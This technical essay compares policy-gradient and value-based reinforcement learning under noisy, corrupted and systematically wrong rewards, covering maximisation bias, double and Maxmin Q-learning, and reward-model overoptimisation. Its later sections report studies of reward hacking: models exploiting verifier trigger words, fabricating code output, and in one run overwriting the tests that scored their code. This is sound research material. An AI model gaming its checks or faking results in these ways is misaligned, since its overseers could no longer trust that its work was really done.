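Deep Q-networks break several of these conditions. They replace the table with a neural network and usually keep the step size well above zero. Even in a table, a constant step size α leaves permanent noise with a standard deviation of σ√(α/(2 − α)). At α = 0.1, this is 23% of the noise in a single reward.

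### Why the maximum is too high

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each has an estimate that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. Jensen's inequality gives the general rule:

E[maxₐ Q(s′,a)] ≥ maxₐ E[Q(s′,a)]

The left-hand side is what the Q-learning target contains on average, and the right-hand side is the value the agent needs. The difference between them is the maximisation bias.

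Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated its size for one simple case. If m actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −w and w, the average excess in the target is

γw(m − 1)/(m + 1)

With ten actions and γ = 0.9, the bias is about three-quarters of the largest possible error. It is largest when all actions have equal values. There is no bias if the best action's value is so far above the others that the errors can't change which action looks best.

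Thrun and Schwartz studied overestimation caused by errors from fitting a network, and van Hasselt later showed that noisy rewards also cause it when action values are stored in a table. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) proved that when all actions in a state have equal true values, errors from any source make the highest estimate exceed the true value if they cancel across the actions without all being zero. They also found large overestimates when they trained DQN on Atari games, which are deterministic, so removing reward noise would not remove the bias.

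Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states, multiplied by γ at each step, and each of those states can add more bias. In practice the excess is larger where rewards are noisier or where more actions have similar values, so the agent ranks states wrongly. If the excess were equal everywhere, the agent's choices would not change. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that Q-learning should fail in an unfavourable task with five actions, 60 steps and a final reward of 1, unless the errors stay below about 0.009.

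Van Hasselt's roulette experiment shows how long the bias can last. The agent could place any of 170 bets of $1, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, or walk away for a reward of $0. Every bet led back to the same table, and the discount factor γ was 0.95. After 100,000 updates of every action with step size 1/n, Q-learning's value estimates for the bets were between $22.63 and $22.67, even though all the conditions for convergence held.

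The error lasted because of the step size. Each bet's target includes γ times the value of the best bet, so most of any overestimate shared by all the bets carries over into their targets. Once the noise has averaged out, the overestimate shrinks only as n^−(1−γ), here n^−0.05. The first 100,000 updates remove less than half of it, and removing 90% would take about 10²⁰ updates. Step sizes that shrink more slowly, as 1/n^0.8, brought the values down to about $9.60 in the same 100,000 updates, which was still high enough to keep the agent gambling.

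### A bad state with ten actions

A smaller example allows a direct comparison with policy gradients. An agent can avoid a state and receive 0, or enter it and choose one of ten actions. Each action gives a normally distributed reward with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1 and ends the episode, so the agent does better on average by avoiding the state.

After n samples of each action, every estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The largest of ten independent standard normal variables averages 1.54, so the highest of the ten estimates averages −0.1 + 1.54/√n. This average stays above zero until n is about 237, or 2,370 samples across all ten actions.

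| Samples per action | Average of the highest estimate | Chance that entering looks better than avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 82% |
| 237 | 0.00 | 47% |
| 1,000 | −0.05 | 1% |

With a constant step size, the state may look attractive indefinitely because the noise never fully averages out of the estimates. At α = 0.1, this noise keeps the highest estimate at about +0.25 on average, and the step size would have to be below roughly 0.008 to bring that average under zero.

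For a REINFORCE agent that starts with a uniform policy, the average reward is −0.1 after entering the bad state and 0 after avoiding it, so the expected gradient points away from the bad state from the first batch. If the agent enters in half of the episodes, a batch of 100 still pushes it towards the bad state about a quarter of the time. But its errors go in both directions, and it pools the rewards of all ten actions. The mean of the 2,370 rewards that leave Q-learning undecided would be almost five standard errors below zero.

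This contrast depends on the ten actions being equally bad. If one action instead had a reward of 1 and the other nine had −0.3, the average under a uniform policy would be −0.17, so the expected policy gradient would at first point away from the state even though it is worth entering. Q-learning uses the highest action value, so it would value the state correctly once the noise was small. The policy-gradient agent evaluates its current behaviour instead of the best available behaviour, which avoids the maximisation bias but makes it slower to learn that a state is worth entering when only one action there is good.

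The figure of 237 also depends on the agent sampling all ten actions equally. An agent that mostly takes the highest-valued action keeps testing the actions it overestimates, so it usually corrects those estimates sooner. The bias comes from taking the maximum of the estimates, not from learning values. A value-based agent that averaged the ten estimates under a uniform policy would arrive at −0.1, as REINFORCE does.

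### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

The maximum is biased because the same noisy number both picks the action and supplies its value. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning splits these jobs between two tables, A and B. After each step the agent chooses one table at random to update. If it chooses A, it looks up the best next action according to A but takes that action's value from B:

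Qᴬ(s,a) ← Qᴬ(s,a) + α [ r + γ Qᴮ(s′, a*) − Qᴬ(s,a) ], where a* is the action with the highest Qᴬ(s′,·)

The update for B swaps the roles. Because the tables learn from separate experiences, a lucky run of rewards that makes an action look best in A does not raise its value in B. In the ten-action example, B's estimate for the chosen action averages exactly −0.1 with any number of samples. The estimate is still noisy, and with ten samples per action, split evenly between the tables, it is positive 41% of the time, compared with 99% for the single maximum.

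The double estimate can be too low when the actions differ in value. If one action is worth 1 and another 0, and noise makes A pick the worse one 30% of the time, the estimate averages 0.7 instead of 1. Van Hasselt proved that the double estimate is never too high on average, and is too low whenever A sometimes picks an inferior action. In roulette, where nearly all bets are equally bad, he found no significant underestimation.

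Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues' neural-network version of Double Q-learning, avoids training a second network. It chooses the action with the current network and takes that action's value from the target network, an older copy that DQN already keeps to stabilise its targets. The two networks share most of their errors, so part of the bias remains. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated action values in 56 of 57 Atari games.

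Nagarajan and colleagues trained two value functions that each evaluate the actions the other selects, as in the original method, but share most of one network. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the games and improved on Double DQN's score in 47. The average score over the middle half of the results rose by 31%. Fully separate networks reduced the estimates further, often to below the true values, but raised the average score by only 23%. Giving each separate network its own stored experience lowered the estimates again and made performance substantially worse. So a less biased estimate does not guarantee a better policy. These games had no added reward noise, so the results do not show how the variants would rank under a noisy evaluator.

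Self-correcting Q-learning gets a similar effect from a single table by comparing its successive versions. Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, choose the next action with an adjusted value,

Qₙ(s′,a) − κ [ Qₙ(s′,a) − Qₙ₋₁(s′,a) ]

and then use the unadjusted Qₙ for that action in the target. If a lucky reward has just lifted an action from 0.2 to 0.5, a correction strength κ of 2 lowers it to −0.1 for the purpose of choosing. A different action will probably win, and the lucky reward will not enter the target. Zhu and Rigotti recommend κ between 2 and 4, and more when rewards are very noisy.

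In an idealised setting, they prove that the resulting bias lies between the overestimate of the single maximum and the underestimate of double Q-learning, and that some κ removes it. Nobody knows that κ in advance, and too large a value leads to underestimation. Successive Q-learning tables also don't satisfy the proof's independence assumption, so the proof motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its behaviour in practice. In their tests, the method did better than double Q-learning when rewards varied a lot and learned faster than ordinary Q-learning when they varied little.

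### Taking the lowest of several estimates

SAC and TD3 are also prone to overestimating action values, even though their actions are continuous and they never compute a maximum over them. Kuznetsov (2023) explains why in *Adapting Double Q-Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic values highly, including some that the critic overvalues by mistake, and the critic's next target then uses those inflated values.

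TD3's remedy is to train two critics and put the lower value in the target:

target = r + γ min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′)), with a′ chosen by the policy

When the lower of two critics' estimates is used, an action is overvalued only if both critics overestimate it. However, taking the minimum also biases the estimate downward. If the critics' errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the policy's action does not depend on them, the lower estimate averages 0.56σ below the true value. The method works when this downward bias roughly offsets the upward bias from the policy's search for high-valued actions, but the formula has no parameter for adjusting the balance.

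Maxmin Q-learning (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) lets the designer adjust the balance between overestimation and underestimation. It keeps N estimates of every action's value, takes the lowest estimate for each action, and then takes the highest of those across actions. Lan, Pan and colleagues derive the average bias for the case that Thrun and Schwartz studied, with equal true values and errors spread evenly between −w and w. For ten actions, the target is on average 0.82γw too high with one estimate, 0.46γw with two and 0.19γw with three. With four estimates the bias is almost zero, and with eight the target is 0.40γw too low. The right N depends on the number of actions and on how much their values differ, so in practice the designer has to tune it.

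Lan and colleagues also ran one of the few tests that vary only the reward noise. They used Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and receives −1 per step until it reaches the top. They added Gaussian noise to this reward, trained each algorithm for 1,000 episodes, chose the best step size for each algorithm and noise level, and averaged the results over 100 runs. With little noise, Q-learning, double Q-learning and Maxmin performed about equally. As the variance grew, Q-learning and double Q-learning became much less stable than Maxmin. At a standard deviation of 50, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps, and double Q-learning still had episodes of more than 400 steps late in training.

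Because the algorithms were tuned separately, this is good evidence that the form of the target matters under resampled noise. But they were all value-based, so the test does not show whether REINFORCE or PPO would have done better. Noise of that size would also make the gradients of REINFORCE and PPO extremely variable.

### Moving from the maximum to the average

A critic can avoid taking the maximum by averaging the next state's values under the current policy, which replaces the Bellman optimality operator with the ordinary Bellman operator. Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, compared the two in a small tabular task. When they added zero-mean noise to the next state's values, the maximising critic's estimates settled above the true optimum, while the averaging critic's estimates hardly changed. Without noise,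 the maximising critic learned faster, because an averaging critic cannot assign a state its full value until the policy has learned to act well there.

Their method starts with the maximum and ends with the average. In the tabular version, the target is a weighted mix of the two, and the weight on the maximum falls steadily from 1 to 0. For continuous actions, they instead train the critic with an expectile loss, which multiplies squared errors by τ when the target is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below. At τ = 0.9, a target above the estimate counts nine times as much as one below it by the same amount, so the critic learns something close to the best outcome. Training starts with τ near 1 and lowers it to 0.5, where the critic learns the mean.

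On ten simulated locomotion tasks with noise-free rewards, this raised TD3's average score from 493 to 740 and SAC's from 658 to 746. With a noisy evaluator, the expectile loss could do harm early in training because it applies to the whole target, including the reward. It would therefore favour scores that are high only by chance as well as good next actions. The averaging target used by the end of training has no maximisation bias, but it estimates the current policy's values, which remain below the optimal ones if the policy has stopped improving too early.

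### When overestimation helps

An agent that overestimates an action tries it and discovers the error, but one that underestimates an action may avoid it and never correct the estimate. Lan and colleagues demonstrated this asymmetry with a task much like the ten-action example. Going right ended the episode with a reward of 0, while going left led to eight actions with rewards distributed uniformly within 1 of their mean. When the mean was −0.1, every algorithm eventually learned to go right, and double Q-learning did so fastest. When the mean was +0.1, ordinary Q-learning learned to go left fastest, and double Q-learning converged to a suboptimal policy.

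Overestimation therefore helps when the noisiest part of the task is also valuable. With a language-model judge that samples its verdicts, the noisiest part would be the responses it judges least consistently, which are not necessarily good.

Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish the accidental optimism of maximisation bias from a deliberate exploration bonus. A bonus goes to actions the agent has rarely tried and shrinks as it learns about them. Maximisation bias appears only after updates, and bootstrapping can spread it to actions the agent has tried many times. In some of the Atari games they tested, DQN's scores fell just as its overestimates began to grow, while Double DQN was much more stable.

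### Corrupted and heavy-tailed rewards

Averaging works poorly when a few rewards are extremely wrong. Maity and Mitra study this problem in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2026), where an adversary can replace each reward, with probability ρ, by any value. In one of their tests, the true mean rewards lay between 0 and 10, and the adversary subtracted 10,000 from as few as one reward in a thousand. That lowers the average by 10, the full range of the true means. Ordinary Q-learning converges to this corrupted average, so more data does not help.

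One variant of Q-learning stores every reward received for each state and action. At each visit, it splits that history in half, uses one half to set cut-offs for extreme values, and averages only the rewards in the other half that fall between them. If this average exceeds a plausibility threshold, which tightens as data accumulates, the algorithm replaces it with 0. It then uses the result in place of the latest reward in an otherwise ordinary Q-learning update.

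Maity and Mitra prove that the remaining error consists of a part that shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T steps and a permanent part proportional to σ√ρ/(1 − γ), which is larger if the agent visits some actions rarely. Neither part depends on the size of the adversary's values. Maity and Mitra also prove that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on σ√ρ/(1 − γ). An uncorrupted reward with standard deviation σ can be σ/√ρ above its usual level with probability ρ, which raises its mean by about σ√ρ, and the learner cannot distinguish these rare payoffs from corrupted rewards. If the uncorrupted rewards have no noise, this ambiguity disappears, and the median recovers them exactly.

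The simulations included two standard grid tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent earns a reward of 1 for crossing a frozen lake, and the adversary replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of those rewards with −10 or much lower values. Even when only 10% of the rewards are replaced with −10, the average reward for success is −0.1, so an agent that learns the average exactly will avoid the goal. In CliffWalking, the reward for a fall is −100, and the adversary sometimes replaced it with a large positive reward. A false reward of 1,000 for one fall in ten is enough to make the average reward for falling positive.

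Ordinary Q-learning had large errors in these tasks, while the robust versions came close to the true optimal values. In CliffWalking, Maity and Mitra evaluated the learned policy with clean rewards, because the corrupted training reward can rise as the policy gets worse. They also found that heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, substantially degraded ordinary Q-learning even without an adversary.

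The method needs many rewards for exactly the same state and action, and Maity and Mitra leave extending it to neural networks for future work. A language model almost never produces the same long response twice, so the method would have no reward history to trim. Trimming also fails against a repeatable error, because the error makes every reward in the history wrong in the same way.

GRPO instead limits outliers by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which caps every advantage no matter how extreme the reward. But a huge outlier also makes the other advantages in its group almost identical, so the update barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones among the rest.

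### Limiting large temporal-difference errors

A method that works with neural networks can limit the update instead of cleaning the reward. The temporal-difference error is the gap between a bootstrapped target and the current estimate. For a critic that learns state values, it is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The temporal-difference error δ contains noise from both the reward and the critic. Many actor-critic methods use δ to update both the critic and the policy, so one inaccurate reward can worsen both.

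Kobayashi (2026), in *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error*, passes the values through a sigmoid S before comparing them. In the simplest version, S(V(s) + δ) − S(V(s)) replaces the temporal difference error δ. This difference is nearly proportional to δ for small errors but levels off for large ones, so it can never exceed 0.5 in size when V(s) is in the middle of its range. A second version leaves δ linear but shrinks the update when V(s) approaches the top or bottom of the estimated range of returns. The full algorithm blends the two and sums four sigmoids spaced across that range, which weakens updates at several levels, not only at the extremes.

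Kobayashi ran the tests on two simulated robot tasks, a running robot and an arm that pushes an object, with 28 random seeds. He made learning noisier in three separate ways: removing the ensemble of critics, using a less robust target network, and replacing each reward with a random draw around its recent average. The full algorithm was robust on both tasks, while the same actor-critic without the sigmoids lost more performance. A variant of SAC was the most robust on the running task but very fragile on the pushing task. The results combine all three conditions, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from handling reward noise.

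Limiting δ can also discard real information. If an action usually gives no reward but occasionally gives a large one, the rare large rewards look like outliers, and an update that levels off will undervalue the action. Kobayashi raises the related concern that ignoring some experience may slow learning in large exploration problems.

Another experiment replaced the task reward with a score for imitating an expert policy. The expert's actions were sampled randomly, so the same behaviour could earn different scores. The SAC variant failed completely. Kobayashi suggests that its action-value critic caused the failure, because small changes in the action could produce large misleading gradients. This would be consistent with a weakness in more value-based methods, but the algorithms differed in more than the critic. The new algorithm, which limits its updates, did better than the standard actor-critic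 with both a well-trained expert and a poorly trained one. However, switching from the good expert to the poor one reduced both algorithms' performance by about the same amount, so limiting the updates did not make the new algorithm less sensitive to a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour.

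## What happens when the reward errors are systematic

Averaging over more data removes random noise from the reward, but not systematic error. An agent that fully maximises the reward model's output learns whatever behaviour the model scores highest, whether it uses policy gradients or action values. The two families can still differ in which errors they encounter during training and how quickly they act on them.

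### How much a wrong reward can cost

Suppose the evaluator's reward is never wrong by more than e at any step. The errors in a return then add up to at most e + γe + γ²e + …, or e/(1 − γ), so the evaluator can overrate or underrate any policy by no more than that. In the worst case it underrates the truly best policy by e/(1 − γ) and overrates a worse policy by the same amount. If the worse policy comes out ahead as a result, its true return can be lower by at most the sum of the two errors:

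loss in true return ≤ 2e/(1 − γ)

With e = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 10, a tenth of the highest possible return if true rewards lie between 0 and 1. For example, a robot might choose between two endless loops with true rewards of 0.50 and 0.41 per step. An evaluator that underrates the better loop by 0.05 and overrates the worse one by 0.05 gives them 0.45 and 0.46. The robot picks the worse loop and loses 0.09 at every step, a discounted total of 9. In a task with a single decision, the robot could lose at most 0.1 from the same maximum error.

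The bound applies to any policy that is optimal under the evaluator's reward, so it doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. But it is only useful if the error is small everywhere. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, point out that the failures people worry about most violate this assumption. For instance, an agent trained on a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

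Everitt and colleagues reproduced the problem on a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four goal tiles had a reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. With e = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound allows a loss of 20, although no policy can earn more than 10. After a million steps, Q-learning's observed reward averaged about 0.92, but its true reward averaged between 0.01 and 0.03. A version that chose actions by softmax had a true average of 0.03 to 0.11. An agent that picked at random among all the tiles above a reward threshold did much better with four goal tiles, with a true average of 0.67 to 0.77. The experiment had no policy-gradient agent.

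Everitt and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can solve the problem in general. Any environment with rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r but the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its average true rewards in the two must add up to 1. Every agent's worst-case regret, its shortfall against an agent that knows the true reward, is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

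The theorem applies to both policy-gradient and value-based methods, but it allows any corruption of the reward, and real evaluators are rarely that bad. Even if we assume that at most two states are corrupt and high rewards are common, an agent that treats rewards only as evidence about the true reward can still do almost as badly as possible, because it can observe each state's reward only from that state. If it could observe each reward from more than 2q states, at most q of them corrupt, it could find the true reward by majority vote.

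### With a KL penalty, both families aim for the same policy

A KL penalty makes the end point depend on the reference policy as well as on the reward. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive that end point first for a single decision. The policy that maximises the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference policy π₀ is

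π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/τ)

The temperature τ sets the strength of the penalty. A policy-gradient method moves towards this policy directly. Soft Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that includes the penalty, learns an estimate q(a) of each action's reward and uses it in the same formula to choose actions. Once its estimates are accurate, the two policies are identical. Schulman and colleagues extend the result to tasks with many steps.

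If the evaluator makes a repeatable error, both families put the wrong reward into this formula. Suppose the reference policy is 1,000 times more likely to give a correct answer, which scores 1, than a worthless answer that the evaluator scores at 1.2. At τ = 0.1, the gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the worthless answer by exp(2), or 7.4, so it is still 135 times less likely than the correct one. At τ = 0.02, the factor is about 22,000, and the worthless answer becomes 22 times more likely than the correct one. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) notes that ordinary Q-learning is the zero-temperature limit. In that limit, the policy always chooses the worthless answer.

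The two methods have related updates as well as related end points. Rearranging the formula gives q(a) = v + τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)), where v is a level shared by all actions, so an update to q changes both the policy and v. Schulman and colleagues show that the gradient of soft Q-learning's squared error splits into a policy gradient and a correction to v, provided the agent samples its actions from the policy that q implies. The correction is needed because adding a constant to every action's value leaves the policy unchanged, as *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains, so the policy gradient alone cannot determine that constant.

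The match breaks when the agent uses stored experience or a separate exploration rule, because it then samples actions from some other distribution. Schulman and colleagues built a Q-learning method without a target network or a schedule of random exploration, and it learned Atari games in much the same way as A3C, an actor-critic method. This suggests that differences between the families are more likely to come from exploration and data reuse than from learning values itself. The Atari rewards were correct, though, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the evaluator is faulty.

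### Which errors attract a policy gradient

A policy gradient gives most weight to what the policy already does. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out the consequences for a softmax policy that gives one response to one prompt. In the simplest case, where no two responses share features, the score (or logit) of response y changes at the rate

change in score of y = π(y) × A(y)

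where A(y) is the response's advantage under the evaluator's reward. A response with probability 0.5 and an advantage of 0.1 gains 0.05 per unit of time. One with probability 0.0001 and an advantage of 0.5 gains 0.00005, a thousand times less. When responses do share features, each also moves the scores of those that resemble it.

This makes some reward errors harmless. If the evaluator misscores a bad response but the score is still below the policy's starting average, the response has a negative advantage and generally still loses probability. An error on a very improbable response also has little effect, even if the score is far too high. Shang and colleagues prove that, in this case, training on the faulty reward produces nearly the same policy as training on the true one for a limited time. The proof holds only if the response's starting probability is exponentially small in the length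 of training, so it guarantees only a delay. Given enough exact updates, this simple policy would still find the highest-scoring response.

A policy can get stuck on a mediocre response for a long time. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and hundreds of bad ones with a reward of −1 share the remaining probability. The average reward is −0.44, so the best response has an advantage of 1.44 and the mediocre one 1.24. Each response's score rises at a rate equal to its advantage times its probability, which is 0.014 for the best response and 0.37 for the mediocre one. Because the mediocre response's score rises 26 times as fast, the best response at first loses probability even though its own score is rising. Once nearly all the probability is on the mediocre response, the average reward is close to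 0.8, the best response's advantage has shrunk to 0.2, and its probability is tiny. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can take arbitrarily long to move to the best response if that response starts out rare enough.

When an evaluator wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score, it removes the trap and speeds up learning of the true task. The opposite error, giving a middling score to a common but bad response, creates a new trap and slows learning. Checking which response the evaluator ranks first would miss this error, because the correct response still has the highest score.

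The trap also appeared when Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a neural network, Qwen3-1.7B, on prompts with two formatting constraints. When one constraint was much easier to satisfy at the start, a reward of 0.5 for each satisfied constraint could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while a reward given only for satisfying both led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both designs tended to work. In some other cases with very unequal constraints, the partial reward succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the outcome doesn't depend only on the starting probabilities of satisfying each constraint.

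The theory worked less well for choosing a reward model. Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with RLOO against each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They compared each reward model's ranking accuracy with the gain in true reward from training on it. A modified accuracy, which doesn't penalize a wrong ranking when the wrongly preferred response still scores below the policy's average, usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help, although the theory implies that errors on them hardly matter. The theory assumes exact gradients and a single prompt, and either simplification could explain why its predictions didn't match the results more closely.

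### Exploration can expose an error sooner

Q-learning updates its value estimate for each action it tries, without scaling the update by the policy's probability of choosing that action. Many versions also try actions with low estimated values. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated value. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, it tries each action at least once per 100 steps on average.

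The following comparison is reasoned from the update rules, not from an experiment. Each agent's usual action earns a reward of 0.8, and the evaluator wrongly gives another action a reward of 1. The policy-gradient agent initially chooses the overrated action with probability 0.0001. It uses a step size of 1 and its average reward as the baseline. The Q-learning agent initially values the overrated action at 0 and uses a step size of 0.1.

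| Event | Policy gradient | Q-learning, ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| First try of the overrated action | After about 10,000 draws | After about 100 steps |
| Overrated action becomes the usual choice | After about 30,000 draws | After about 1,600 steps |

The times in the second row depend on the step sizes, while those in the first depend only on how the agents explore. The same behaviour that exposes Q-learning to the overrated action also lets it find good actions that a policy gradient misses, so if the reward of 1 had been correct, the Q-learning agent would have improved much sooner. This preference for the overrated action strengthens with every visit, unlike maximisation bias, which shrinks as noise averages out.

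The contrast weakens or reverses in larger tasks. If an exploit requires two specific unusual actions in a row, ε-greedy exploration finds it about once in 10,000 attempts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ε-greedy exploration would pick a given unlikely token once in a million steps, a hundred times less often than a policy that gives the token a probability of 0.0001. Many value-based methods don't use ε-greedy exploration. SAC, for example, samples from its policy, so it also rarely takes very improbable actions.

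A direct test would vary only the exploration rule and keep the evaluator's mistake the same. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) comes closest. It trained Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, and A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, on the same small environments, partly to illustrate how off-policy and on-policy agents differ on safety problems. But Rainbow and A2C, like PEBBLE and PPO, differ in more than exploration. The analysis also dropped the worst quarter of runs to reduce variance, and those may be the runs in which an agent got stuck on a misleading reward.

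### Triggers planted in a verifier

The policy-gradient side of the argument has better evidence. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using their altered arithmetic checkers to assign rewards. They used a variant of GRPO with four responses per question. Before this training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% of questions correctly at the sampling temperature used in training. The table gives their accuracy afterwards, in per cent.

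| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that lack the bracket | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

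False rejections did little lasting damage in most cases, because the models learned to avoid the format that caused them. They did this even when the checker rejected every response in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its responses. False acceptances did much more harm, because a model that can always trigger one earns full reward whether or not its answer is right.

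The two keywords had such different effects because each brought its own style of answer. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, while models rewarded for "python" wrote code they could not run and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, calculated from the correct verdicts, of the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are right more often than others.

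They then trained OLMo3-7B separately on each of 51 three-word triggers. Before this training, the model already used each trigger in 5% to 15% of its responses. Four of the triggers show the pattern.

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
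| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Triggers that appeared alongside correct answers became more common as those answers did, and learning then stopped early. A common trigger that appeared alongside wrong answers destroyed performance. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt. A rarer trigger that appeared alongside wrong answers disappeared, and the model learned almost as well as with a correct checker.

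Gupta and Joshi summarise these results as showing that the loss follows the trigger's conditional advantage times its initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but do not fit a product of the two, and the four examples do not support one. From top to bottom, the products are about 0.033, 0.011, −0.008 and −0.017. The best result occurs at −0.008 and the worst at −0.017, while the two examples with positive products plateau. The sign of the conditional advantage affects whether training can collapse, and the frequency matters most when the sign is negative.

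Shang and colleagues' formula may explain why frequency matters. When two behaviours both earn full reward, the one that starts out more probable gains probability faster. As the average reward approaches 1, the advantage of the less probable one shrinks towards zero. A rare trigger can therefore lose to correct reasoning even though the checker always rewards the trigger. This is a conjecture, since the simplest form of the formula ignores the features that responses share.

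A trigger that the model never produces has no effect on training. When Egashira and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model never wrote the trigger "python" during training, and its learning curve looked like the one from training with a correct checker. This is the clearest support for the claim that a policy gradient is unaffected by reward errors on outputs the policy never samples. An ε-greedy agent choosing among a few actions would probably have found the equivalent error.

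A verifier can have a higher J before training and still leave the model with lower accuracy. Egashira and colleagues restricted the checker that accepted near misses to those on one side of the correct answer. It then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models did worse, apparently because the reward pushed them towards consistent over- or underestimation. By contrast, making the "python" trigger less reliable helped. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and when it worked half the time, the models did not exploit it. Once a model gets most questions right, answering correctly earns more reward on average than a trigger that works half the time.

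Chance also affects whether a model finds an exploit in a verifier that nobody altered on purpose, so a single run without an exploit is weak evidence that the verifier is safe. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which 5 of 10 runs against a language-model judge collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly into empty responses. In another, a model could overwrite the tests that scored its code, and 2 of 8 runs learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone. In a third, with a judge that accepted stock openings, 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

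### Overoptimising a learned reward

Preference models give graded scores, so their errors can vary in size and the agent can exploit them by degrees. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard account of what happens as a result. The study used a large reward model as the true reward and had it label 100,000 comparisons. It then trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised language models against them, either with PPO or with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. The learned reward kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then, with enough optimisation, fell.

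They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted one curve for each method:

best-of-n: true gain = d(a − b·d)

PPO: true gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model, and b is smaller for larger reward models. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same learned reward, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimisation. When they compared the methods at equal learned reward, the curves looked more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak.

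Gao and colleagues infer from the fall in true reward that the errors must have some structure other than independent, normally distributed noise. If the learned reward were the true reward plus such noise, fixed for each response, choosing responses with a high learned reward would partly select for noise that happened to be high. If the noise varied as much as the true reward, half of any gain in learned reward would be real, but the true reward would never fall. The errors may instead be larger in the unusual responses that heavy optimisation produces, such as very long ones.

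A KL penalty did not improve the best trade-off between true reward and KL divergence in these experiments. It worked like early stopping, halting the policy at a smaller KL divergence on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to PPO's settings.

Later work found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a language model directly on preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO curve to their results, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the data don't clearly favor the logarithmic form.

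Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for an idealised case in which true rewards are normally distributed across responses:

true gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

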